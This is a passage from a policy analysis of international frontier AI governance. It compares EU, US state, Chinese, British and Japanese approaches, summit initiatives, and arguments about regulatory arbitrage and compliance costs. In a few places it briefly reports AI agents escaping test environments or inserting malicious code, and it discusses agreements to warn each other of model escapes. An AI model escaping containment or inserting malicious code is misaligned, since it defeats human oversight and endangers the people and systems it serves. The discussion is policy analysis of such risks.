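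Research on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is a better test because it looked at what companies did. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. A similar study of frontier AI would check whether developers give users outside Europe the same safeguards as users in Europe.

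The Code of Practice's influence abroad is harder to isolate. Its signatories must write a safety framework, and a developer would have little reason to write a different one for each country. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their own frameworks before experts began drafting the Code. So the EU adopted a practice that American and British laboratories had started, and added deadlines, mandatory reporting to the AI Office and possible fines. These additions are what could spread from the EU, but companies have less reason to adopt them voluntarily.

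Siegmann and Anderljung also predicted how EU ideas might reach the United States. They thought Congress was unlikely to copy the EU directly, but that states such as California might, as California had with data protection. Companies facing several state laws might then lobby for one federal law.

California's SB 53 resembles the Code, though it is unclear how much California took from it. Both require a published or filed safety framework, a report on each new model and prompt notice of serious incidents, and California's governor signed SB 53 less than three months after the EU published the Code. But the AI bill he vetoed in 2024 already required safety plans, and SB 53's compute threshold comes from an American executive order. Siegmann and Anderljung themselves warned that two governments may write similar rules because one copied the other or because both faced the same risk. New York's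 borrowing from California is much clearer, since its legislators replaced their own text with one close to SB 53.

Companies are now asking Congress for a single national rule, as the forecast suggested. If Congress passes one based on the state laws, that would be better evidence of a California effect than of a Brussels effect.

### Countries said to have followed the EU

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, months after the EU adopted its own law, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) considers the act's "high-impact" AI category equivalent to the EU's high-risk category, but finds the Korean obligations far narrower and the means of enforcing them very limited.

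Korea also requires safety measures for "high-performance" AI, its nearest equivalent to the EU's models with systemic risk. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports that this class is defined partly by training compute of at least 10^26 operations. That threshold is the same as California's and ten times the EU's. Korea thus appears to combine a European structure with an American definition of an advanced model. Its maximum fine is far smaller than the EU's.

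Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls it a clear example of the Brussels effect, because it classifies AI by risk and uses concepts similar to the EU's. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026) also finds many familiar terms, but with many discrepancies and vague points for the government to clarify. A frontier developer that complies with the EU's AI Act therefore can't assume that the same terms create the same duties in Vietnam.

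The two laws may also differ in scope. The first article of Vietnam's law, as translated in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes research and development, which the AI Act excludes until a model reaches the market. That doesn't necessarily mean Vietnam's law restricts research, however, and the law is also meant to promote innovation.

Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025. Like the EU's, it sorts AI systems by risk and bans practices such as manipulation and social scoring. These provisions cover how people use a system, and they resemble the part of the AI Act that the Commission proposed in 2021 more than the later duties for frontier models.

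Brazil's bill comes closer to those later duties. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 has rules for general-purpose systems and uses the EU's idea of systemic risk, though the lower house could still change it.

Countries can copy a law's categories much more easily than they can set up an office that can test a frontier model and fine its developer. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of the EU's 1985 law on liability for defective products, which more than a dozen countries copied even though it had led to little litigation even in Europe.

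Many governments haven't copied the AI Act at all. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* gives several explanations. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin thinks the Act is too complex to be a model, because it combines product safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes. Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that the EU moved ahead of international efforts, such as the G7's work on AI and the Council of Europe's treaty. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* adds that Bradford's theory may overestimate the Act's influence because of how AI markets work and how the EU wrote the law.

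The sceptics have the better case on frontier models. Several countries have adopted the EU's vocabulary, but none of the laws described here gives a regulator outside the EU powers close to the AI Office's.

### American pressure and European delays

The Trump administration treats EU digital rules partly as a trade issue. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. Trump threatened the EU with tariffs again after it fined Google in July 2026.

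These disputes were mostly about competition and online content, but they could also affect the AI Act. An EU official quoted by The New Indian Express admitted that the EU might hold back against American firms. If companies expect this, they have less reason to change a model, even for Europe. Pressure on the EU may also discourage smaller countries from copying its rules, because they have less to bargain with if Washington threatens them.

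The EU has also weakened its own example by postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk AI through the Digital Omnibus. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act's most important influence might come from these requirements, which other countries could treat as an international gold standard. South Korea's and Vietnam's laws took effect before these requirements, so their officials could not see how the European rules worked in practice.

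The delay matters less for frontier models, because the Omnibus barely changed the duties that apply to them. How much those duties influence other countries will depend more on how the AI Office uses the powers it has had since August. A well-argued decision against a large developer would give other governments a practical example to follow, but if the office went a long time without issuing one, the law would look optional.

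Some Europeans have concluded that rules alone won't give them enough influence. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that Europe must do more than export regulation. The same EU official and the lawmaker Brando Benifei want Europe to build its own technology. Benifei also wants a publicly funded AI laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN.

That would take years and a lot of money. The EU estimates that it needs at least €500 billion in investment for technological sovereignty and is mobilising about €30 billion for seven large AI computing centres, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

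### Von der Leyen's invitation to the developers

Von der Leyen tried a more direct approach in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026. She said she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts "to pace the frontier", that is, to slow the development of the most capable models.

Von der Leyen's main concerns were hacking and models that help build more capable versions of themselves. She cited agents that had escaped test environments or inserted malicious code. A week earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. Von der Leyen argued that if the people building the technology were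 clear about the danger, governments should be too.

She said the AI Act put Europe in a position to shape global efforts. The Act gives her a reason to call the companies together, but it doesn't regulate how fast they develop AI. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it can't order OpenAI to wait six months before training its next model in the United States.

The Commission could still help the companies by explaining what kinds of cooperation on safety it would accept. It enforces the EU's competition rules, which an agreement to slow down might break. Von der Leyen did not say whether she had this in mind.

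Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions to the speech, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Trump has dismissed the alarm about AI safety, and an agreement on the pace of AI development would have little effect if the US government discouraged companies from keeping it. Thirteen days after the speech, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House accord, which does not commit them to slowing down.

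By early December, no public report had appeared of the talks taking place. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. They heard from Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible. Afterwards António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, said Europe's experience with the AI Act could help it shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. The leaders plan to return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

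## What the US, China, the UK and Japan offer other countries

The EU offers other countries a law they can copy, while the other four governments offer legislatures less they can use. The United States promotes American products. China has founded an international organisation, and its companies give models away. The United Kingdom shares its testing skills, and Japan promotes a voluntary code for developers.

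A country can accept any of these offers without changing its own law, but they could still affect how it oversees AI. Officials who learn AISI's methods can check what a developer tells them, while a health ministry that depends on an American company's servers may hesitate to fine that company.

### American packages for foreign buyers

In July 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14320 directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI systems. The order also called for other countries to adopt American standards and governance models along with the technology. Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program that October, according to *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026). The department now calls it the American SI Exports Program, using the administration's term "super intelligence".

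American companies apply in groups, each led by an "anchor" company. A group's package must contain AI hardware, data tools, models, security measures and applications for particular industries, as IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* explains. Salesforce's package, for example, combines its own cloud service, AI agents and models with other developers' models, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

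The US Department of Commerce received 78 applications by the end of June and chose 33 groups on 16 November. American diplomats will offer these packages to foreign governments and companies from what the department calls a "menu". The sellers get faster export control reviews, help from American officials in dealing with foreign governments, and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support with a single foreign deal, in which they supply only the parts the buyer needs.

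The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* points out that being chosen brings government support but not an export contract. The 33 groups are therefore evidence of what American companies want to sell, but not of foreign demand. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. It will be hard to tell which deals those are, because companies such as Microsoft and IBM had large foreign businesses long before the programme existed.

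The programme also has few people to sell the packages. The Foreign Commercial Service, which leads the work abroad, has about 200 staff and works at about a third of American diplomatic posts, according to IANS's *US steps up AI, minerals race against China*. David Fogel, a Commerce official, told Congress that the service's offices still cover about 95% of the world economy, so the posts without one must be mostly in small economies, including some of the developing countries that China is courting.

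Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists standards as part of a package. Buyers would get these standards mainly as features of the product. If Kenya's health ministry bought a package, it would get American security settings and perhaps American limits on what the model will answer. The purchase would not create a Kenyan law or give Kenyan officials any new right to test the model or be told about incidents.

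The US is also restricting some of the same technology. IT之家 reports that on the day Commerce named the 33 groups, the department tightened controls on advanced AI chips and extended its licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A data centre company in Jakarta might now prefer an approved package because the seller's licence application gets priority.

The administration offers AI exports to other countries but has not supported common international rules. It refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says it reportedly refused because it disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and the environment. In September 2026, Trump likewise promised the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Fogel described AI exports as a race with China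 that "America has to win", and a government that sees exports this way has little reason to accept international limits on its own companies.

### China's new organisation and its open-weight models

At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China also released its Global AI Governance Action Plan there, according to Fudan University. The plan's 13 points range from digital infrastructure and training to common standards and safety, and none is binding.

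WAICO has a firmer legal basis because governments join it by treaty. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November China counted 38 founding members. None is in the EU, although the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az reports that Beijing has invited the European Commission to join.

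WAICO did not start operating when the treaty was signed. China was the first country to ratify the treaty, and on 9 November its foreign ministry was still promising to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported. Russia's government has since accepted the treaty too. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the treaty takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so the date may apply only to Russia.

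WAICO is meant to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). In 2025 a Chinese diplomat, Ma Zhaoxu, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Beijing now emphasises capacity building, or helping developing countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. Most of this work is still at the planning stage.

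Countries can join WAICO without adopting Chinese rules. Kazakhstan and Vietnam both signed the treaty, and both have AI laws that resemble the EU's. A developing country can reasonably take training from China, legal categories from the EU and chips from the US. But if WAICO's technical standards become common in its members' public contracts, Chinese companies that helped write those standards would have an advantage.

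China's open-weight models have already spread much further than its ideas about governance. A hospital in Tanzania can download one without signing a contract or waiting for its government to ratify a treaty. CNA reports that Chinese developers also argue that security teams can inspect and modify such models for defensive work. Hugging Face used them this way after the July break-in.

A downloaded model keeps the habits its developer trained into it, including any reluctance to discuss Chinese politics, though users can often remove these by retraining it. China's filing rules and security assessments do not cover the model's use in other countries. If a hospital abroad used the model, the hospital's own government would have to decide whether it was safe enough for patients, and might have nobody who could test it.

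### British testing and the Manchester Compact

AISI belongs to a network of government bodies that study and test advanced AI. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first members included the US, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. The members have run tests together, partly to find out why two laboratories can get different results from the same model. Britain became the network's coordinator in December 2025, when the members replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

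A country with no specialists of its own can use the results of a shared test. The test doesn't oblige a developer to do anything, but a country with a frontier AI law can attach consequences to the results.

Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries in November 2026. He had not announced a budget or said which countries would come first. AISI's own access to new American models is uncertain, so Britain can teach other governments how to test models but can't promise them access to the latest ones.

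Burnham's more ambitious proposal is the Manchester Compact, an agreement he wants the G20 countries to reach under Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office describes four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
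4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third guardrails would be the easiest to turn into law, since the EU, California and Illinois already have versions of at least one of them. Britain has neither, so Burnham is asking other governments to agree to duties that British law does not impose on frontier developers. The first is much harder, because a government could require human control without anyone knowing how to achieve it, given the doubts AISI's directors expressed about current safety techniques.

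AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The leaders would then agree on the Compact at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A year would be a long time to wait if reports of AI-assisted attacks kept rising at their recent rate. Burnham told MPs that Britain's cybersecurity agency had received more of these reports in November than in the previous six months combined.

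The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement because the United States, China, Japan, the UK and the EU are all members. But its leaders normally decide by consensus, and their declarations aren't legally binding. The United States could insist on weaker wording, and even a strong declaration would protect people only after national legislatures acted on it.

### Japan's voluntary code

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. That October the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing for risks before and after release, reporting a model's limitations, protecting its weights and helping people identify AI-generated content. Japan later set up a "Friends Group" for countries outside the G7 that support the process.

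The code had no system for checking what companies did until February 2025, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework. A company fills in a questionnaire about how it identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and governs itself, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first 20 organisations to report included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Japanese companies such as NEC, Fujitsu and SoftBank, but no leading Chinese developer.

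These published answers let readers compare how companies describe their own precautions, which is a more concrete result than WAICO or the Manchester Compact has produced so far. But the OECD doesn't inspect the models or verify the answers. A company can also decline to report without paying a fine, and is probably more likely to decline if it has something to hide.

Japan has found voluntary cooperation insufficient at home and plans to introduce penalties, which could change what it offers other countries. If the Diet required developers to report on severe risks and accepted the OECD questionnaire as part of that report, other countries could copy the requirement without designing their own form. This would also suit Anthropic, which has asked for one report that satisfies several governments.

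Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to host an international AI summit as soon as possible, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. UA.News' *Japan's Takaichi calls for international AI cooperation* reports that her government links the summit to its updated vision of a "free and open Indo-Pacific". That phrase usually refers to cooperation among countries worried about China's power, so which countries Japan invites may matter as much as what they discuss.

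### Which offers could change a law

| Offer | What other countries get | Who has accepted | Effect on their law |
|---|---|---|---|
| American SI Exports Program | Hardware, models, security tools and applications | 33 groups of sellers chosen | None |
| WAICO | Training and, later, technical standards | 38 founding members | A treaty to ratify, but no known duties for developers |
| Chinese open-weight models | Models to run and modify | Anyone who downloads one | None |
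| AISI's expertise | Test methods and advice | Members of the testing network | None, though officials can use test results under their own laws |
| Manchester Compact | Common principles | Nobody yet | Only if governments legislate afterwards |
| Hiroshima code | A voluntary code and public reports | 20 organisations in the first round | None |

By early December, none of these offers had visibly led a country to pass a frontier AI law, whereas the EU's example seems to have partly prompted the laws in Vietnam and South Korea. Technical standards and tests have the best chance of influencing such laws later, because legislators often refer to them instead of writing the details themselves. If an Indonesian law required developers to pass "internationally recognised" cyber tests, for example, its effect would depend heavily on whether officials recognised AISI's tests or WAICO's.

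Products can make such laws harder to enforce if they leave a government dependent on one foreign supplier. Open-weight models reduce that dependence, but they leave the government without a supplier to contact when something goes wrong.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 participants, many of them by video. They included the leaders of Japan, the UK and six other countries, the US Treasury secretary, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, France, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain signed it, and no EU officials were on the list of participants. The Next Web reported that ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta.

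The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on the work of the testing network that Britain coordinates. The tests would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) explains that results that aren't sensitive would go into a public collection in a standard format. AISI currently often publishes results without naming the models, a problem the collection could solve.

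Developers also agreed to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and include a way to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Many countries would need new laws to keep these promises, so the Paris Call comes closer than the other proposals to asking governments to change their laws. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

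Japan declined to sign. The government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, said it was too early to commit to a particular approach, and Takaichi said countries could oversee models in different ways. A working group had begun reviewing Japan's AI law only 12 days earlier and had not yet decided what developers should report, so signing could have committed the government to an answer. Kihara also said the government had received the meeting's schedule only in the second half of the previous week, though he did not give that as a reason for declining.

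Britain's absence from the six signatories of the Paris Call is more surprising, because the text relies partly on a network that Britain leads and covers much the same ground as Burnham's guardrails. The British government may have wanted to save its support for its own Compact. In February 2025 it had also refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, which it considered too vague on global governance and national security. China signed that declaration, but neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call, so almost every leading developer is based in a country whose government has not made the Call's commitments.

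### China, the United States and the pace of AI

After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development in September 2026, Chinese state media attacked them. China Daily described the calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and objected to a global safety framework without China. The Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance, CNA reported.

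The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, and leading companies have an interest in rules that preserve the current ranking. But if only American companies slowed down, their Chinese competitors would benefit, and a six-month pause could remove most of the American lead. The plan would preserve that lead only if Chinese developers also had to slow down or couldn't get the chips they need to catch up.

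Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, replied that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ mainly in how they describe and rank them. Their preferred methods differ too. Anthropic wants independent monitors inside AI companies, whereas China relies on state standards and outside testing. China has also deliberately slowed companies down, as in 2023, when Chinese developers delayed their chatbots for months while regulators finished the rules.

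In a November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei still included measures to manage the pace of frontier development among his principles for AI laws, alongside testing and audits. But he has not persuaded Trump, and Beijing is pushing to integrate AI into every industry. The US and Chinese governments may be closer to each other on pace than to the American companies.

AI was due to be a major topic in talks between the US and China later in September. Two months on, the two countries were still promoting rival groups. Before the November summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the US to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The US has its own initiative, Pax Silica, which the EU has joined. It is meant to protect the supply of chips and other AI technology against China.

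Pax Silica is about supply chains and WAICO is mostly about development, so they don't compete on safety rules. A narrower agreement, in which the US and China warn each other when a model escapes from a test, might be more realistic. Each government has reason to fear the other's models, and the agreement would not require either country to slow down or join the other's organisation.

### The United Nations

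The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum but the least power over developers. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can give poorer countries evidence they couldn't afford to collect, but it can't demand access to a model.

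China presents WAICO as a complement to the UN. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing in July and said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His attendance gave the new organisation some legitimacy, although most UN members have not joined it.

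On 23 November Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His deadline falls in the same week as the Manchester summit. Diplomats will probably have to negotiate the framework and the summit text at once, and a government that dislikes one could use the other as an excuse to delay.

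## Whether differing rules weaken oversight

Governments are unlikely to agree soon on one set of rules for frontier AI. Critics say that differing rules let developers escape strict ones, push governments to weaken their own, and waste money. Defenders say that governments can learn from each other's experiments, that companies find several regulators harder to influence than one, and that the strictest large market's rules can improve safety everywhere.

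### Moving to the most permissive place

The argument that developers will escape strict rules has three premises:

1. A developer can avoid a rule by training or releasing its model somewhere else.
2. Doing so costs less than complying.
3. The model can still harm people in the country with the strict rule.

The first premise is mostly wrong about training, because the EU's AI Act applies to providers anywhere if their systems affect the EU market, as *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out.

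The second premise fits some industries better than AI. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether sales of new digital tokens shifted to Europe after US securities regulators signalled tougher enforcement in 2017. Sellers could move cheaply because they sold online to buyers around the world. A frontier developer needs enormous data centres and specialised staff. California hosts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to the United States Studies Centre.

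According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to places with little oversight. No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its training because of a safety law, but California's law is less than a year old and companies rarely explain such decisions.

Developers sometimes release models later in places with stricter rules, though GovAI found that data protection law was the main regulatory reason. In 2026, the US export order and Anthropic's American-only release of Mythos 5.1 did more to keep models from foreign users than any safety law is known to have done.

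The third premise is the most convincing. A model released only in the United States could still help a hacker attack a hospital in Leeds. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict British rules might deny people in the UK the benefits of AI without reducing global risks much.

A shared law would not completely solve this problem, because officials can apply the same text differently. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which national authorities supervise companies testing new systems. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that some companies will look for the least demanding sandbox.

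### The fear of losing a race

Governments may also weaken their rules because they think safety duties slow companies down, that a short delay could decide who leads in AI, and that rival countries will not accept similar duties. OpenAI used this reasoning in March 2025, when it asked the federal government to override state laws, arguing that they could make the US lose its lead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025).

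There is some evidence that this fear affects laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined individual provisions in places with no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK and Japan. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted some of the most demanding duties, while places with more developed AI industries often preferred voluntary approaches. We would expect this pattern if governments with more to lose were more cautious, but the study could not establish its cause, and none of the four drafts had become law.

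Governments mostly kept or tightened their rules for advanced AI in 2026, when they should have weakened them if fear of losing a race were decisive. Illinois required outside audits after California and New York had dropped them, Japan proposed penalties, and the EU kept its duties for frontier models when it postponed other parts of the AI Act.

The race argument also does little to support a single American law. Replacing three state laws with an equally strict federal one would not change what Chinese developers have to do. It would help American companies compete only if complying with the overlapping state laws were expensive.

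### The $600 billion estimate

People who argue against overlapping rules assume that complying with several laws costs a lot, that the extra laws add little safety, and that a national law would remove most of the cost. The best-known figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035.

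About $39 billion of this would come from cheaper government contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade, and puts the productivity gain for workers who use AI at 15%. It then assumes that preemption would increase AI adoption by 20%:

20% × 15% × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

The other $561 billion would be extra tax revenue. CCIA took its growth figure from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), which projected that AI would make US output 1.5% higher by 2035. CCIA added this gain to the official forecast year by year and multiplied the total by 17.3%, the usual federal share of output.

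Arnon's 1.5% is the difference between an economy that uses AI and one that does not. CCIA mistakenly uses it as the difference between an economy with preemption and one without. This credits preemption with the entire benefit of AI, as if state laws would otherwise stop AI from raising productivity at all.

If Arnon's projection describes what happens with state laws in place, and preemption adds 20% to the gain, as CCIA assumes for contracts, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion. The total would be about $151 billion, a quarter of the published figure. Even that total depends on the 20%, for which CCIA offers no evidence.

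Arnon's own very preliminary estimate was that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade. CCIA expects preemption alone to save 50% more than that. According to Third Way, the Congressional Budget Office's 2026 forecast also includes some productivity growth from AI, even though states already have AI laws.

CCIA's figure has changed a lot with its assumptions. The same economist, Trevor Wagener, had estimated up to $269 billion six months earlier in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

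| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra adoption from preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The estimate also provides little information about frontier laws. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but its data was last updated on 10 July 2025, before California, New York and Illinois enacted their three frontier laws.

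Other cost figures have the same limitation. ACT | The App Association (2025) cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs because of its AI law. That law, since replaced, did not cover frontier models. Conflicting rules of this kind could burden a small company that sells software in many states, but the three frontier laws put their main duties only on large developers.

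### One safety document for several laws

Frontier developers don't appear to have published what these laws cost them, but their safety documents give some idea of how much work they can reuse across jurisdictions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's complete safety framework under California's law, but only the public summary of a fuller document under the EU's Code of Practice.

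OpenAI combined the two sets of risks. Its definition of severe harm includes California's thresholds for deaths and damage, and its list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which the Code covers but California's law does not. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as still exploratory, so listing a risk in a shared document doesn't mean a company knows how to measure it.

Anthropic also has one compliance framework for California's law "and other regulatory requirements". The risks Anthropic listed when it introduced the framework did not include manipulation, so the company probably needs to do more to meet the EU's requirements. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has drafted a sample framework based mainly on the EU's Code and partly on California's law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) warns that the text may not fully comply with the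 Code or the law.

Developers can reuse most of the expensive work, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities, under both sets of rules, but they must report the results to the public in California and to the AI Office in the EU. Reporting twice has some value because officials can question details that a company would not publish.

### What governments learn from different rules

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* argues that if states try different rules, Congress can copy the ones that work. It compares nine texts up to June 2026: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the voluntary commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", its term for a federal law built from the state laws. Hung (2026) sees persistent pressure to centralise power over AI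 in ways that weaken the states' capacity to regulate it.

So far, state legislators have learned more about which rules can pass than about which rules work. New York adopted most of California's text less than three months after California's law took effect. Legislators also dropped the "kill switch", a requirement to be able to shut a model down completely, without trying it. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 included this requirement, but CSIS found it in none of the newer state bills.

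Better evidence will be hard to get because the same few developers have to follow all the laws. If a company's models became safer after its first Illinois audit, researchers would struggle to tell whether the audit or the EU's rules had caused the improvement. They could more easily compare how officials work. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's regulators have rule-making power that California's lack, and researchers could study how they use it.

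### Lobbying several regulators

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the industry it is meant to oversee. Where several authorities make rules, a company that wants to avoid a duty has to persuade each of them, and the duty can survive if one refuses.

The history of outside audit requirements gives this argument some support. CSIS reports that New York dropped its requirement after fierce opposition, and that California added one to its bill in July 2025 but later removed it. Illinois kept its requirement. CCIA also failed to stop a broad AI law in Connecticut, which the governor signed in 2026 after the group had asked for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast.

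OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, however, so it was not a simple defeat for the industry. CSIS also found that largely the same companies, experts and campaign groups took part in debates on both sides of the Atlantic. Regulators who hear the same advice may make the same mistakes, even if no company controls them. Regulators also have to compete for a small number of specialists.

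Relying on one rule is risky because no other government can make up for its weaknesses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement of California's law would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If Congress made that law the only national standard, Illinois could not add its audit requirement.

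### Whether strict rules raise practice elsewhere

Like the Brussels effect, the claim that the strictest large market improves safety everywhere depends on whether companies can limit their precautions to that market. Schwab and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about this for the EU's rules on frontier models.

Strict rules can also improve companies' practices only where those companies were doing less than the rules require. According to CSIS, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a great deal of overlap between the Code and companies' existing safety policies. The laws may matter more for keeping those policies in place. Anthropic argues that California's law prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition increases. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety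 Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is still legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework.

### Whether the regimes are converging

CSIS concludes that governments increasingly agree on how to regulate frontier models but not on which models and risks to cover. Nearly all the texts it compared require developers to write and publish a safety plan, assess risks and reduce them. But the comparison did not include China, Japan or any British law, and the agreement looks much weaker with them included.

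| | Safety plan | Incident reports | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Full plan for the AI Office; public summary only if needed to address risk | 2 to 15 days | Independent experts test the model, with exceptions |
| California and New York | Published, with redactions | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York | Developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
| Illinois | Published, from 2028 | 72 hours, from 2027 | Auditor checks compliance, not whether the model is safe |
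| US federal government | No duty | No duty under AI law | Voluntary review; six companies promise audits |
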